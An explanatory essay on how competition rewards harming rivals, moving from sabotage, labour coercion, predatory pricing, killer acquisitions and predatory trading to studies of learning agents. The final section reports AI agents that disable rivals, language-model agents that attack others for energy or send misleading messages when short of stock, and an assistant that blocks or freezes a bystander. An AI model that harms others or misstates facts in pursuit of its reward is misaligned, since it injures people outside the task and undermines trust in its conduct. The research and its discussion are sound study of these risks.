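Suppose two workers compete for a bonus of 1,000, and luck matters enough that each unit of lead in measured output raises a worker's chance of winning by one percentage point. A worker can gain a unit of lead, worth 10, by producing a unit of output or destroying a unit of the other's. Suppose also that effort becomes expensive faster than sabotage does, with the e-th unit of effort costing e²/10 and the s-th unit of sabotage costing 2s. Each worker increases both until the last unit of each costs 10.

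| Bonus | Effort | Sabotage | Output left per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Raising the bonus from 250 to 1,000 helps the employer. Raising it to 4,000 makes both workers try twice as hard, but each destroys everything the other produces, so the employer gets nothing. Each worker still has an even chance of winning the bonus, as they would if neither had done anything. The best bonus depends on how easy sabotage is. A bonus that would cause ruinous sabotage in a kitchen might be safe for accountants in separate offices.

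Sabotage also becomes less attractive as the number of competitors grows. If A ruins B's work in a field of two, A removes its only rival, but in a field of fifty, A takes the risk and the other 48 competitors get most of the benefit.

### When others copy the top earner

Rank can matter even if nobody pays a bonus for it. Suppose four shopkeepers each earn 20, and one starts spreading rumours about the others. The one spreading rumours loses 1 in wasted time, costing each rival 3 in lost custom, and so earns 19 while the others earn 17. A shopkeeper who cared only about their own earnings would not do this. But if the others judge a strategy by who is earning most, they will start spreading rumours too.

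Shopkeepers who spread rumours earn 2 more than those who don't, so the others copy them until all four do it. Each then pays 1 for its own rumours and loses 9 to the others', which leaves it with 10. Copying doesn't reverse this, because a shopkeeper who stops earns only 11 while the rest rise to 13, so the others have no reason to copy it. Copying therefore makes all four act as if they were spiteful, even if none of them is.

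Whether spreading rumours puts the gossip ahead depends on the number of shops. Suppose the rumours do 9 of damage in total, spread evenly over the rivals. With four shops, each rival loses 3. With ten, each rival loses only 1, the same as the gossip, so the gossip is no longer ahead and the others have no reason to copy it. With more than ten, the gossip falls behind. The economist Mark Schaffer made an argument of this kind in 1989 against the idea that markets always select the firms that maximise profit. When there are few enough firms to affect each other's earnings, a firm that gives up some profit to reduce its rivals' profits by more can outlast them. The same reasoning underlies Hammond and colleagues' concern that selection for relative performance could make AI systems aggressive.

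### Whether competition favours "locusts"

If competition rewards agents for harming rivals even at a loss to themselves, it might eventually weed out agents that care about anything besides winning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this possibility in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, for a far future in which AI does nearly all the work and people have solved the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals they are given.

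Carlsmith separates two problems that earlier writers often treated as one. In some forms of competition, all the players would prefer a different outcome. The rumours are an example, because every shopkeeper would rather earn 20 than 10 and so would welcome an agreement to stop. He is optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier to reach and enforce.

Carlsmith is more worried about competitors that wouldn't want an agreement. Many people who think about the long-term future make what futurists call the strategy-stealing assumption, that an agent with good values can copy whatever strategy works for its rivals and differ only in what it does with its winnings. For example, someone who wants to help people and a machine that wants to make paperclips could both begin by gathering resources, and neither would have an advantage. Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust-like"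 agent, which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Its rivals can't copy this without destroying what they were competing for, and they can't persuade it to stop, because consuming resources is its goal.

The two-player contest gives a rough idea of how much such tastes matter. Suppose A enjoys building weapons so much that it recovers half of their cost in pleasure. This has the same effect as doubling A's effectiveness, so A spends 44.4 to B's 22.2 and wins two times out of three. Counting its pleasure, A nets 44.4, so it would still accept an even split of the prize without weapons, which gives it 50. If A recovered three quarters of the cost, it would net 64 from the contest and B only 4. A would then refuse an even split, but both would do better with 70 for A and 30 for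 B. The room for a deal vanishes only when weapons cost A nothing, as they would a true locust. One member of Carlsmith's audience objected that real agents are more likely to be "half-locusts". In this model, B can still bargain with them, but may have to accept less than half the prize.

Carlsmith lists other ways good values might be a handicap. An agent may refuse to lie or steal, may have to protect frail humans, or may stop to consider whether its strategy is right while a rival carries on. He concedes that locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he chose their values to defeat the assumption. He also concedes that whatever process produces future competitors may never produce locusts. And he doubts that one can rank agents on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

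He tentatively concludes that the best futures probably require substantial restraint on competition, at least from locusts. He finds this frightening too, because any authority strong enough to stop locusts from arising could become a tyranny or prevent all further change.

One commenter thought Carlsmith was overestimating the danger and gave defence about an 80% chance of having the advantage in space. Places in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first could protect its resources with little effort. If each unit of effort by the defender counts for four of the attacker's in the two-player contest, the attacker nets only 4 out of 100, which might not be worth the journey. On this view, ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Other commenters asked for the reasoning behind the 80%. The same commenter allowed that the most efficient structures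 in space might be hard to defend, and put the chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy space as it spread, at around 40%. An agent that can destroy everything is a threat however good the defences are, so the 80% estimate leaves out a large part of the problem.

Another audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets weight wants by ability to pay. Two machines, one making staples and the other paperclips, could trade efficiently without doing anybody any good.

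*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026), the transcript of a talk by the researcher Beren Millidge, makes the most developed case for optimism. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which limits its success. Human kindness also evolved under intense competition, because groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't. On this account, anger is useful because it makes people punish cheats. In the town of four shopkeepers, a fine of more than 2 on each offender would eliminate the gossip's lead.

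Beren doesn't claim that competition always has this result. It requires, among other conditions, that agents have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, and remember who cheated them. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating is safe, so that they rely on general rules such as "don't steal". Future AI systems might not meet these conditions. Some might become far stronger than others, or clever enough to do without rules, and agents with a single fixed goal would have less to trade than people do. Beren takes some comfort in the fact that a coalition can still restrain an agent that is stronger than any other but weaker than all the others combined.

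Predation threatens that coalition because an agent that can weaken its rivals one at a time never has to face them all at once, provided each rival stays out of the fight until it is attacked. Even a coalition that holds together may protect only its members. Carlsmith points out that people who cooperate with their equals are often not nice to the weak, who have little to offer a coalition and little power to punish it.

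## Markets in which removing rivals and exits pays

Serfs were in this weak position. They could do little to punish a landlord, but the landlord needed their work and would spend money to stop them leaving. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, note that for most of human history, employment usually relied on the threat of force. In such a market, the stronger side gains through the price, as A did in the village.

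### Employers who make leaving costly

Acemoglu and Wolitzky model a single employer and a single worker, who meet by chance. The game has four steps:

1. The employer buys an amount g of "guns", which stands for anything that makes leaving worse, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly courts.
2. The employer offers a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. The worker has no savings, so the wage can't be negative.
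3. The worker accepts or runs away. Running away is worth u − g, where u is the worker's outside option before the employer interferes.
4. A worker who accepts decides how hard to work. Effort is unpleasant but makes success more likely.

Each unit of guns makes running away one unit worse for the worker. The employer can therefore lower the wage for success by one unit and make the punishment for failure one unit harsher, and the worker will still stay. The worker is one unit worse off whether the work succeeds or fails. The employer saves a unit only when the work succeeds, because punishment costs it nothing, however harsh. If the worker succeeds 90% of the time, the employer saves 0.9 units on average, compared with 0.5 if the worker succeeds half the time. Hard work makes success more likely, so employers who want it have more reason to buy guns.

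In the example below, a success is worth 300 to the employer, the worker's outside option is 50, and g units of guns cost g²/100. (Working hard enough to succeed with probability a costs the worker 100 × (−ln(1 − a) − a).)

| Situation | Chance of success | Guns | Wage for success | Worker gets | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns impossible | 61% | 0 | 144 | 50 | 95 |
| Guns possible | 64% | 32 | 121 | 18 | 105 |
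| Guns possible, outside option of 70 | 62% | 31 | 136 | 39 | 92 |
| Guns possible, success worth 400 | 72% | 36 | 142 | 14 | 173 |

Guns raise the employer's payoff by 10 and lower the worker's by 32. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion in their model always lowers the sum of the two payoffs, even though it makes people work harder.

When a worker's outside option improves, the employer buys slightly fewer guns, because a worker who is harder to keep is also more expensive to make work hard, and guns save the employer less when success is rarer. Raising the outside option by 20 therefore leaves the worker better off by 21.

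A coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer. In the bottom row the worker earns 142 for a success, almost as much as the free worker in the top row, but ends up with 14 instead of 50. The model bears on a long dispute about slavery in the American South. The historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found that slaves were highly productive and argued that the system may have been economically efficient. In the model, a coerced worker can produce a lot and be paid fairly well even when coercion leaves the two sides worse off in total.

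**Scarce labour.** In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar suggested that slavery and serfdom arise where workers are scarce, because each worker is then worth more to whoever controls them. Some historians argued almost the reverse, that the labour shortage after the Black Death weakened serfdom in western Europe because the survivors had better places to go. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model includes both effects. Scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more profitable, but it also raises wages outside the coercive sector, which makes coercion less profitable. How much the employer coerces depends on the difference between that price and those wages.

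In the example, that gap starts at 300 − 50 = 250. If a plague raises the value of a success to 330 and the outside option to 60, the gap widens to 270 and the employer buys more guns. If the value rises only to 310 and the outside option rises to 70, the gap narrows to 240 and the employer buys fewer.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to explain why lords in eastern Europe instead tightened serfdom as the population fell. Western demand for eastern grain kept prices high, and the east had few strong cities for serfs to run to. They call this explanation plausible but don't measure either effect. They cite one study with data, Naidu and Yuchtman's *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, on the British laws that let employers prosecute workers for breaking a contract. Its evidence is consistent with the effect Domar had in mind.

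Coercive employers also make it easier for one another to hold workers. If half of the workers who run away end up working for another coercive employer, each unit of guns that employers typically use lowers every worker's outside option by a further unit.

Coercion stops being profitable when force becomes expensive, as it does when the law restricts it, or when workers can leave too easily. In *The economics of child soldiering*, Blattman (2010) applies the same reasoning to rebel groups. Able recruits have good alternatives and run away if coerced, so threats work only on people with poor alternatives. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coerced workers neglect skills that are useful only to their current employer, learn ones that would help them elsewhere, and may even gain by damaging the employer's equipment. This could explain why coercion is common in hard, unskilled work and rare in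 work that needs care.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Employers in the model don't compete to attract workers, which fits a captured slave or a serf tied to the land much better than an ordinary employee. The model also assumes that the employer can't dictate how hard the worker tries. Otherwise, the amount of coercion would no longer depend on the worker's outside option.

A non-compete clause, a contract term that bars a worker from joining a rival for some time after leaving, lowers the worker's outside option without violence. The usual defence is that it encourages employers to train workers. Without a clause, training the water carrier from the earlier example would raise the carrier's outside wage from 5 to 9 and cut A's profit from 7 to 6. With a clause that holds that wage at 5, A's profit would be 10, so A would be willing to pay for the course. The clause doesn't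 lower the pay of a carrier who would otherwise have stayed untrained, but one who would have taken the course anyway loses 4. The defence therefore doesn't apply to an employer that puts the clause in the contracts of people it never trains. A study of wages alone could mislead, since it might miss training that would disappear along with the clauses.

### Selling at a loss to drive a rival out

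Suppose a price war costs A 10 in each of two periods. The rival then leaves, and A earns an extra 5 in every later period. If A values money one period away at 0.9 of money today, the war costs 10 + 9 = 19. The extra profit is worth 40.5 if the rival never returns but only 13.9 if it returns after four periods. A needs the market to itself for at least seven periods to recover more than the war cost, since six periods of extra profit are worth just under 19. The rival can no longer trade at a profit, and once the war is over, buyers have no other seller to turn to.

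*Predatory Price Cutting* (McGee, 1958) argues that a sensible firm would hardly ever start such a war, because it could buy the rival instead. Buying the rival brings in the extra 5 in every period from the first, which is worth 50, while the war nets 21.5. A therefore gains more from buying than from fighting if the price is below 28.5, and the rival's owners should accept any price above what the business is worth under competition.

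He also objected that to force the price down, A has to serve the customers it lures away, and it loses money on each of them. With three quarters of the market and the same costs per unit as its rivals, A would lose three times as much as all of them together. The rivals can shut for a while, leave A with all the losses, and reopen when the price recovers. Even if they go bankrupt, somebody can buy their factories cheaply and start again.

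McGee tested the argument on the most famous supposed predator, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, which a US court broke up in 1911. Standard did about 10% of American oil refining in 1870, and by 1879 it and its allies did 90 to 95%. McGee went through more than 11,000 pages of trial exhibits and testimony. He found that Standard had bought 123 refineries, often making the former owners shareholders, and he found few specific references to price cutting against rival refiners.

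McGee's finding was influential, but it may be wrong. Dalton and Esposito re-examined the same record in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* (2007) and found considerable evidence of predatory pricing. Standard certainly bought a great many of its rivals, but it remains disputed whether price cutting helped persuade them to sell. McGee suggested checking whether Standard paid unusually low prices for rivals where people alleged a price war.

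His theoretical argument also assumes that the law allows the purchase, a gap he acknowledged in passing. Where a competition authority would block the merger, a price war may be the only way to get rid of the rival. Buying rivals can also backfire on a monopolist, because people may set up refineries just to sell them to it.

The best-known reply is that a price war can also deter rivals who haven't arrived yet. A war that costs A 19 and earns it 13.9 loses 5.1 in one town. If the war also discourages entrants in three other towns, and this is worth 2 to A in each, A gains 6 there and the war pays.

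Showing that fully rational entrants would be discouraged took some work. In 1978 Reinhard Selten considered a chain store that faces one possible entrant in each of several towns in turn. Fighting an entrant costs the store more than sharing the market. In the last town there are no later entrants to deter, so the store shares. Everyone can foresee this, so a fight in the second-to-last town would not deter the last entrant, and the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the store never fights.

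Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) changed one assumption by making entrants slightly unsure of the store's payoffs. The store might be one of the rare ones that like to fight. Suppose an entrant gains 1 if the store shares the market and loses 1 if it fights. The entrant stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is at least ½.

In the last town, only a store that likes fighting would fight, so the entrant stays out only if it thinks the probability that the store likes fighting is at least ½. One town earlier, an ordinary store also has a reason to fight, because the next entrant may then think it likes fighting. This makes a fight more likely, so a probability of ¼ is enough to keep the entrant out. The required probability halves with each additional town remaining. With ten towns to go, it is below 0.1%, provided the store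 earns more when an entrant stays out than it loses in a fight.

So a very small doubt can make predation rational, and for most of the game the store doesn't have to fight. This makes evidence hard to find, since the most successful predator of this kind would have started few price wars or none. In 2007 Dalton and Esposito wrote that the US Supreme Court's recent decisions on predatory pricing were out of line with current theory. The models show that a price war can pay, but not that many firms have started one for this reason. The incentive also fades as the store has fewer towns left to defend, or if entrants know exactly what a fight would cost it.

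### Raising a rival's costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a firm can avoid most of McGee's objections by raising its rivals' costs. Suppose A persuades the village to pass a rule on water jars that adds 4 to C's cost per unit and 1 to A's. C now has to charge 8, so A can too. After costs of 2, A earns 6 instead of 3, and B's surplus falls from 6 to 2. A profits from the first day, whether or not C ever closes. A also doesn't need large cash reserves, and its threat is more believable because a rule is harder to reverse than a price cut.

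Salop and Scheffman work out when this pays for a large firm surrounded by many small ones that take the price as given. If the large firm keeps its own output the same, the market price rises by:

> price rise = (rise in the small firms' marginal cost) / (1 + ε / ((1 − s) × εₛ))

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and s is the large firm's share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by ε% (the elasticity of demand) and the small firms increase their output by εₛ% (the elasticity of their supply). The strategy pays if the price rises by more than the large firm's own average cost does.

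Suppose the large firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. The denominator is then 2. A rule that adds 4 to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by 2, and if it adds 1 to the large firm's average cost, the large firm gains 1 on every unit. If ε is 3, the price rises by only 1 and the gain disappears. If ε is above 3, the large firm loses money from the rule, because buyers can do without the product too easily for the price to rise enough to cover the firm's added cost.

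A firm can raise its rivals' costs in many ways. Salop and Scheffman mention product standards, advertising races that small firms can't afford, and an industry-wide wage agreement that hurts rivals who use more labour. A firm can also go after its rivals' suppliers. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly made contracts with electric utilities in 1914 that barred them from supplying power to other aluminium makers. Alcoa wasn't buying electricity from those utilities, only their agreement to withhold it from its rivals.

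Not every increase in rivals' costs is predatory, or even bad for the rivals. If a rule raises marginal costs by more than average costs and buyers have no alternative, the price can rise enough to leave every firm in the industry better off and only the buyers worse off. Salop and Scheffman also acknowledge that buyers may gain from some of these strategies, for example if a race to improve quality raises the product's value to them by more than its price.

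### Buying a rival to close its project

A purchase can itself be predatory, as when A paid C to stop serving B, although McGee thought of purchases as the cheap alternative to predation. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) studied a stark version, in which an established company buys a firm with a promising project and then stops the project to keep it from becoming a competitor.

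Suppose an established drug earns its owner 100. A start-up has a competing drug that would cost 30 to finish and would then earn 60, while the old drug's earnings would fall to 50. The start-up would finish its drug and make a profit of 30. An owner of both drugs would earn 120, only 20 more than from the old one alone, so it wouldn't spend 30 on finishing the new one. The established company can therefore buy the start-up's drug for 40 and shelve it. The start-up gets 40 instead of 30, and the company keeps 60 instead of 50. Patients have one drug instead of two, and they pay more for it.

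To look for such deals, Cunningham and colleagues followed the development of more than 35,000 drug projects. Among acquired projects, they compared those that overlapped with something the buyer already sold or was developing to those that didn't. Any acquisition may disrupt research, so this comparison helps separate the effect of overlap from the effect of being acquired.

Companies were less likely to continue developing the overlapping projects. The difference was larger when the buyer had more to protect because it faced little competition or its patents had a long time left to run. Cunningham and colleagues conservatively estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. The Smith School of Business's *Killer Acquisitions*, a summary of an earlier draft, gives the proportion as about 48 of 758 acquisitions over 21 years.

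A company might also drop an overlapping project for an innocent reason, perhaps because it knows the disease well and can see that the new drug won't work. That would not obviously explain why the pattern is stronger when the buyer's patents have longer to run, and still less why these deals fall disproportionately just below the size at which competition authorities examine a merger. Even so, the estimate implies that more than nine in ten acquisitions in the sample were not made to remove a rival. It also comes from a single industry where, unlike in most, outsiders can see which projects overlap and when work on them stops.

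Killing a project doesn't pay when the old product has little profit left to protect. If the old drug's patent is about to expire, the company in the example would do better to finish the new drug. Killing the project also doesn't pay if other start-ups are close behind with similar drugs, since the company would have to buy them all.

The law directly affects this mechanism, because regulators may never review a small deal. Letina (2024), in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*, notes that authorities hardly ever challenge acquisitions of start-ups. But banning such acquisitions could discourage some founders. The start-up in the example earns 10 more by selling than by competing, and some founders may start a company only because they hope for such an offer.

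### Trading against a fund that must sell

In financial markets, a fund that has to sell quickly loses much of its choice about when to sell and at what price. Brunnermeier and Pedersen give a numerical example of the predatory trading described earlier, in which a fund and a trader hold 8 shares each and the trader can hold at most 10. Other investors will hold more shares only at a lower price, so the price is 100 plus the number of shares the fund and the trader hold together. It starts at 116. The fund then gets into trouble and has to sell all its shares.

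The trader could wait until the fund has finished selling and then buy 2 more shares. It does better by selling its own 8 shares at the same time as the fund and then buying 10.

| | The trader waits | The trader sells too |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 108 | 100 |
| Final price | 110 | 110 |
| The fund receives | 896 | 864 |
| The trader spends, net of its sales | 218 | 186 |

The trader gains 32 and the fund loses 32. The other investors are unaffected as a group, because they sell back the extra shares at the prices they paid. The fund and the trader receive 678 between them in either case, so they are playing a constant-sum game over this period.

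The trader keeps selling even though the price is already below 110, its eventual level, because the fund is still pushing the price down. The trader sells its last share at an average of 101 and can buy it back at 100.50. Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish predatory trading from ordinary price manipulation because the trader's profit comes from the fund's effect on the price, not from its own.

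Competition between predators partly protects the fund. Each predator wants to buy back before the others do, so they switch from selling to buying earlier, and the price falls less far below its final level. With very many predators, the price doesn't fall below that level. The fund still gets less than it would from a quiet sale, because the price drops before the fund has sold most of its shares.

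Other traders' idle money protects the fund better. Suppose three traders can each hold up to 10 shares, and one of them, the fund, has to sell. If each holds fewer than 5 shares, the other two have enough spare capacity that they start buying at once, and the fund may even gain by announcing its sale in advance. But idle money earns nothing unless there is a crisis to use it in, so traders invest until too little is left to prevent predation. Brunnermeier and Pedersen conclude that in equilibrium there is always some chance of predatory trading.

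One forced sale can also lead to others, because the falling price makes other funds that hold the same shares poorer, and those near their limits may have to sell too. The more funds traders expect to fail, the more money each remaining fund needs to survive, so a crisis can happen simply because everybody expects it. A central bank rescue can stop this and also takes away the predators' profit.

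Secrecy matters for the same reason. A fund that needs a loan may have to show its positions to people who could trade against it. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe how Granite Partners' brokers gave it less than 24 hours to produce more cash. Two of them then allegedly sold its assets at below-market prices in an auction that only a few other brokers could join. They also cite a study by Cai, which found that futures traders in Chicago had exploited their knowledge of Long-Term Capital Management's positions. Cai's study is better evidence than a rumour, but it concerns a single crisis.

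### What these markets have in common

In each of these markets, the target's alternatives worsen the predator's terms. A worker who could take another job costs more to employ, a buyer with a second seller pays less, and a fund that can wait to trade gets a better price.

The alternatives must also be slow to return. A price war pays only if new rivals stay away for several years afterwards, and shelving a drug works only if no other laboratory has a close substitute. A fund is in danger only while other investors' money is tied up. Coercion was harder to sustain near cities, which offered other options. A predator therefore has a lasting interest in keeping newcomers out, and may spend more on that than on the original attack.

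Removing rivals and exits pays only when predators are few or can avoid competing with one another. Employers who bid for the same workers can't hold wages down, and traders who race to buy back shares lose part of their profit. If several large firms share a market, each would prefer that another firm paid for the price war.

Finally, nobody can pay the predator to stop. In the labour example, guns cost the worker 32 and earn the employer only 10, so both would be better off if the worker paid the employer 20 not to buy them. But the worker has no savings, and the employer could take the money and buy the guns anyway. Patients would pay a lot to keep a second drug in development, but they are scattered and don't know that it exists. The fund has the money and knows who is selling against it, but its loss of 32 is exactly the trader's gain, so any payment large enough to satisfy the trader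 would leave the fund no better off.

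## How learning agents come to disempower others

The employers and traders in these models know the rules and can work out which actions benefit them. A program trained by reinforcement learning starts by acting more or less at random and gradually repeats whatever earned it reward. It can therefore learn that weakening a rival increases its reward, even though nobody programmed that idea into it.

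### The Gathering game

The classic demonstration is in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). In its game, Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a fixed delay. Each player also has a beam, and a player hit by it twice drops out of the game for a set number of steps. A hit earns no points and costs the target none, so a player can gain from the beam only by collecting apples the rival would have taken.

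To see when that is worthwhile, suppose, with invented numbers, that a player can pick up at most one apple every 5 steps and needs 10 steps to aim the beam.

| New apples | Time-out | Apples lost while aiming | Apples gained from the rival's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 5 steps | 25 steps | 1 | 2.5 |
| One every 5 steps | 5 steps | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two every 5 steps | 25 steps | 2 | 0 |

In the top row, the two players have to share, so removing one doubles the other's harvest. Removing a player in the bottom row doesn't increase the other's harvest, because each already collects as fast as it can.

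After 40 million steps of training, the agents behaved much as this arithmetic suggests, using the beam most where apples were scarce and time-outs were long. These differences appeared early, and when further training changed how often the agents fired, they nearly always fired more.

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents. Those that gave more weight to future reward were more aggressive, because the extra apples arrive only after the work of aiming. (Harris found a similar effect in his maze when agents looked further ahead.) With apples plentiful enough, even these agents left each other alone. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, apparently because practice helps with dodging more than with aiming.

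Agents with larger neural networks fired more. This doesn't establish a general link between intelligence and aggression, because agents with larger networks cooperated more in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by saying that a larger network helped the agents learn the harder skill in each game. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

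To find out what kind of game the agents were playing, the researchers matched aggressive agents from harsh environments with peaceful ones from generous environments. Where individual and group interests clashed, the payoffs mostly formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked. Attacking is better even against an aggressive player because the two take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets.

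### When removing others saves the apples

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the players take. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on the number of apples left nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing a new apple if there are more than four apples around it, and a 1% chance if there are one or two. If there are none, the spot stays bare until the game restarts. The agents again had a beam, which removed a target for 25 steps.

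Training went through three phases. For the first 900 or so rounds, the agents found no use for the beam and mostly stopped firing it. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many as they had when moving at random. From about round 1,500, they learned that removing another agent when few apples were left saved some for themselves. They later did this even when apples were more plentiful, so scarcity explains why the behaviour began better than why it lasted.

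The total harvest recovered as the fighting spread, and slightly exceeded its original level. With some agents always in time-out, fewer were picking at any moment and the apples could grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents depleted the map much more. A group can do better when its members disempower one another, but the improvement here depends on the agents having no gentler way to limit the harvest, such as negotiating quotas.

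The agents fought more than was best for the group. Late in training, taggers (agents that used the beam) earned more on average than non-taggers, however many of each there were, so the equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the total harvest was highest with seven non-taggers in the group. Once there were more than five non-taggers, adding another helped the taggers and hurt the other non-taggers.

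Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested at a rate the apples could sustain, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. It earned more than they did. When all the agents had beams and the map had walled regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but not if one region was richer. The first agent's advantage disappeared when the regions had extra entrances.

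### Scarcity among language-model agents

Later experiments replaced these small networks with large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can plan and write code. In these experiments, the link between scarcity and aggression was more complicated.

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, returned to Gathering with ten players and had a language model write one program that all ten ran. The model was told to maximise the average reward per player and could revise its code after each trial. It saw either the average reward alone or the reward along with measures such as equality and how many players were still active.

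With the fuller feedback, the models wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired, but with reward alone they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted moves. Combat could gain the group little, because a player that removed an identical copy of itself only shifted apples within the group. Still, the routines barely reduced the harvest. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ten players together collected 4.58 apples per step with reward-only feedback and 4.59 with the fuller feedback. The result suggests that sharing the reward removes most of the incentive to attack, but code written by a language model may contain attacks anyway, perhaps because the model has seen many games in which attacking is rewarded.

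In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put pairs of language-model agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used 1 unit per step, and an agent could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. The prompt described the world and the available actions but did not tell the agents to survive. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared in 83.3%.

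All eight models faced the same shortage, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. Changing the prompt to present the situation as a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7% and one Gemini model's from 50% to zero. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the models that never attacked. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials per model, and all these models are now old.

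The evidence is equally mixed for a subtler harm, misaligned messages. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines messages between language-model agents that trade with each other. When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter for that run, the odds that it sent a misaligned message were 1.58 times as high. (If 10% of messages were misaligned otherwise, that would mean about 15%.) When replacement AI models judged the messages, the estimate fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 and was no longer statistically significant. An agent short of stock might misstate facts to get supplies, or it might check fewer facts, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

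### An assistant that helps one person and harms another

The agents described so far competed for something they wanted. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, studied an agent meant only to help. An assistant that doesn't know a person's goals might help by maximising that person's empowerment, a measure of how much control their actions give them over their future. The researchers found that this may inadvertently disempower other people nearby.

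Each world is a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant serves one person, the user. Another person, the bystander, shares the space but was never part of the arrangement. Each person tries to reach a goal, and neither's reward depends on the other's.

In one layout the user starts trapped in a corner. The assistant learns to push a box to the right, which frees the user but blocks the hallway that the bystander needs. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective did not reward doing so.

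The researchers define bystander disempowerment by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant:

> D = J(reference) − J(trained)

Here J is the bystander's expected empowerment over time when the assistant follows a given policy. The bystander is disempowered if D is positive. The definition does not depend on what the assistant wants or whether it gains from the bystander's loss, so it covers accidents as well as predation.

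### Why harmful choices add up

The theory starts with local trade-off actions. Compared with another action available in the same situation, such an action raises the user's future empowerment by at least some amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Pushing the box into the hallway is an example if the push helps the user more than the alternative does.

The theorem says when such choices produce disempowerment overall. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes trade-off actions than the reference assistant does, added up over time. Let ε be the most empowerment that all the other differences between the two assistants could give back to the bystander. Then:

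> D ≥ ηδ − ε

The bystander is therefore disempowered whenever ηδ is greater than ε. The proof is mostly bookkeeping:

1. Split D into the bystander's loss from the extra trade-off actions and its net gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently.
2. Each extra trade-off action costs the bystander at least δ, so the loss is at least ηδ.
3. The gain from everything else is at most ε, by assumption.
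4. Subtracting the largest possible gain from the smallest possible loss gives the result.

Suppose the assistant makes four more trade-off choices in an episode than the reference would, and the bystander loses at least half a bit from each. Those losses total at least 2 bits. If the assistant's other behaviour can restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least half a bit worse off.

The user's gain doesn't appear in the inequality, but it matters because it gives an assistant trained to help the user a reason to choose these actions. The theorem doesn't prove that training will make the assistant choose them often enough, and it gives no way to find ε in advance. Without a limit on ε, an assistant that blocked one door but opened three others might satisfy every other condition and leave the bystander better off.

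A corollary applies the result to bottlenecks. The researchers call an action a bottleneck closure if it removes some places the bystander could otherwise have reached, adds no new ones and lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least δ. A closure that also helps the user is a local trade-off action, so an assistant that makes such closures often enough disempowers the bystander. Burning the village bridge is one such closure, with A as both the assistant and the user.

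### How often it happened

The researchers first tried several kinds of assistant in hand-designed layouts. An assistant with a body that could push and pull boxes disempowered the bystander. One that could only push did about as much harm and helped the user less, so limiting its abilities did not protect the bystander. An assistant without a body, which could move any box from a distance, also disempowered the bystander.

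The researchers then let an assistant without a body freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. The assistant froze the bystander more as training went on, though its objective referred only to the user's empowerment. As the freezing increased, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

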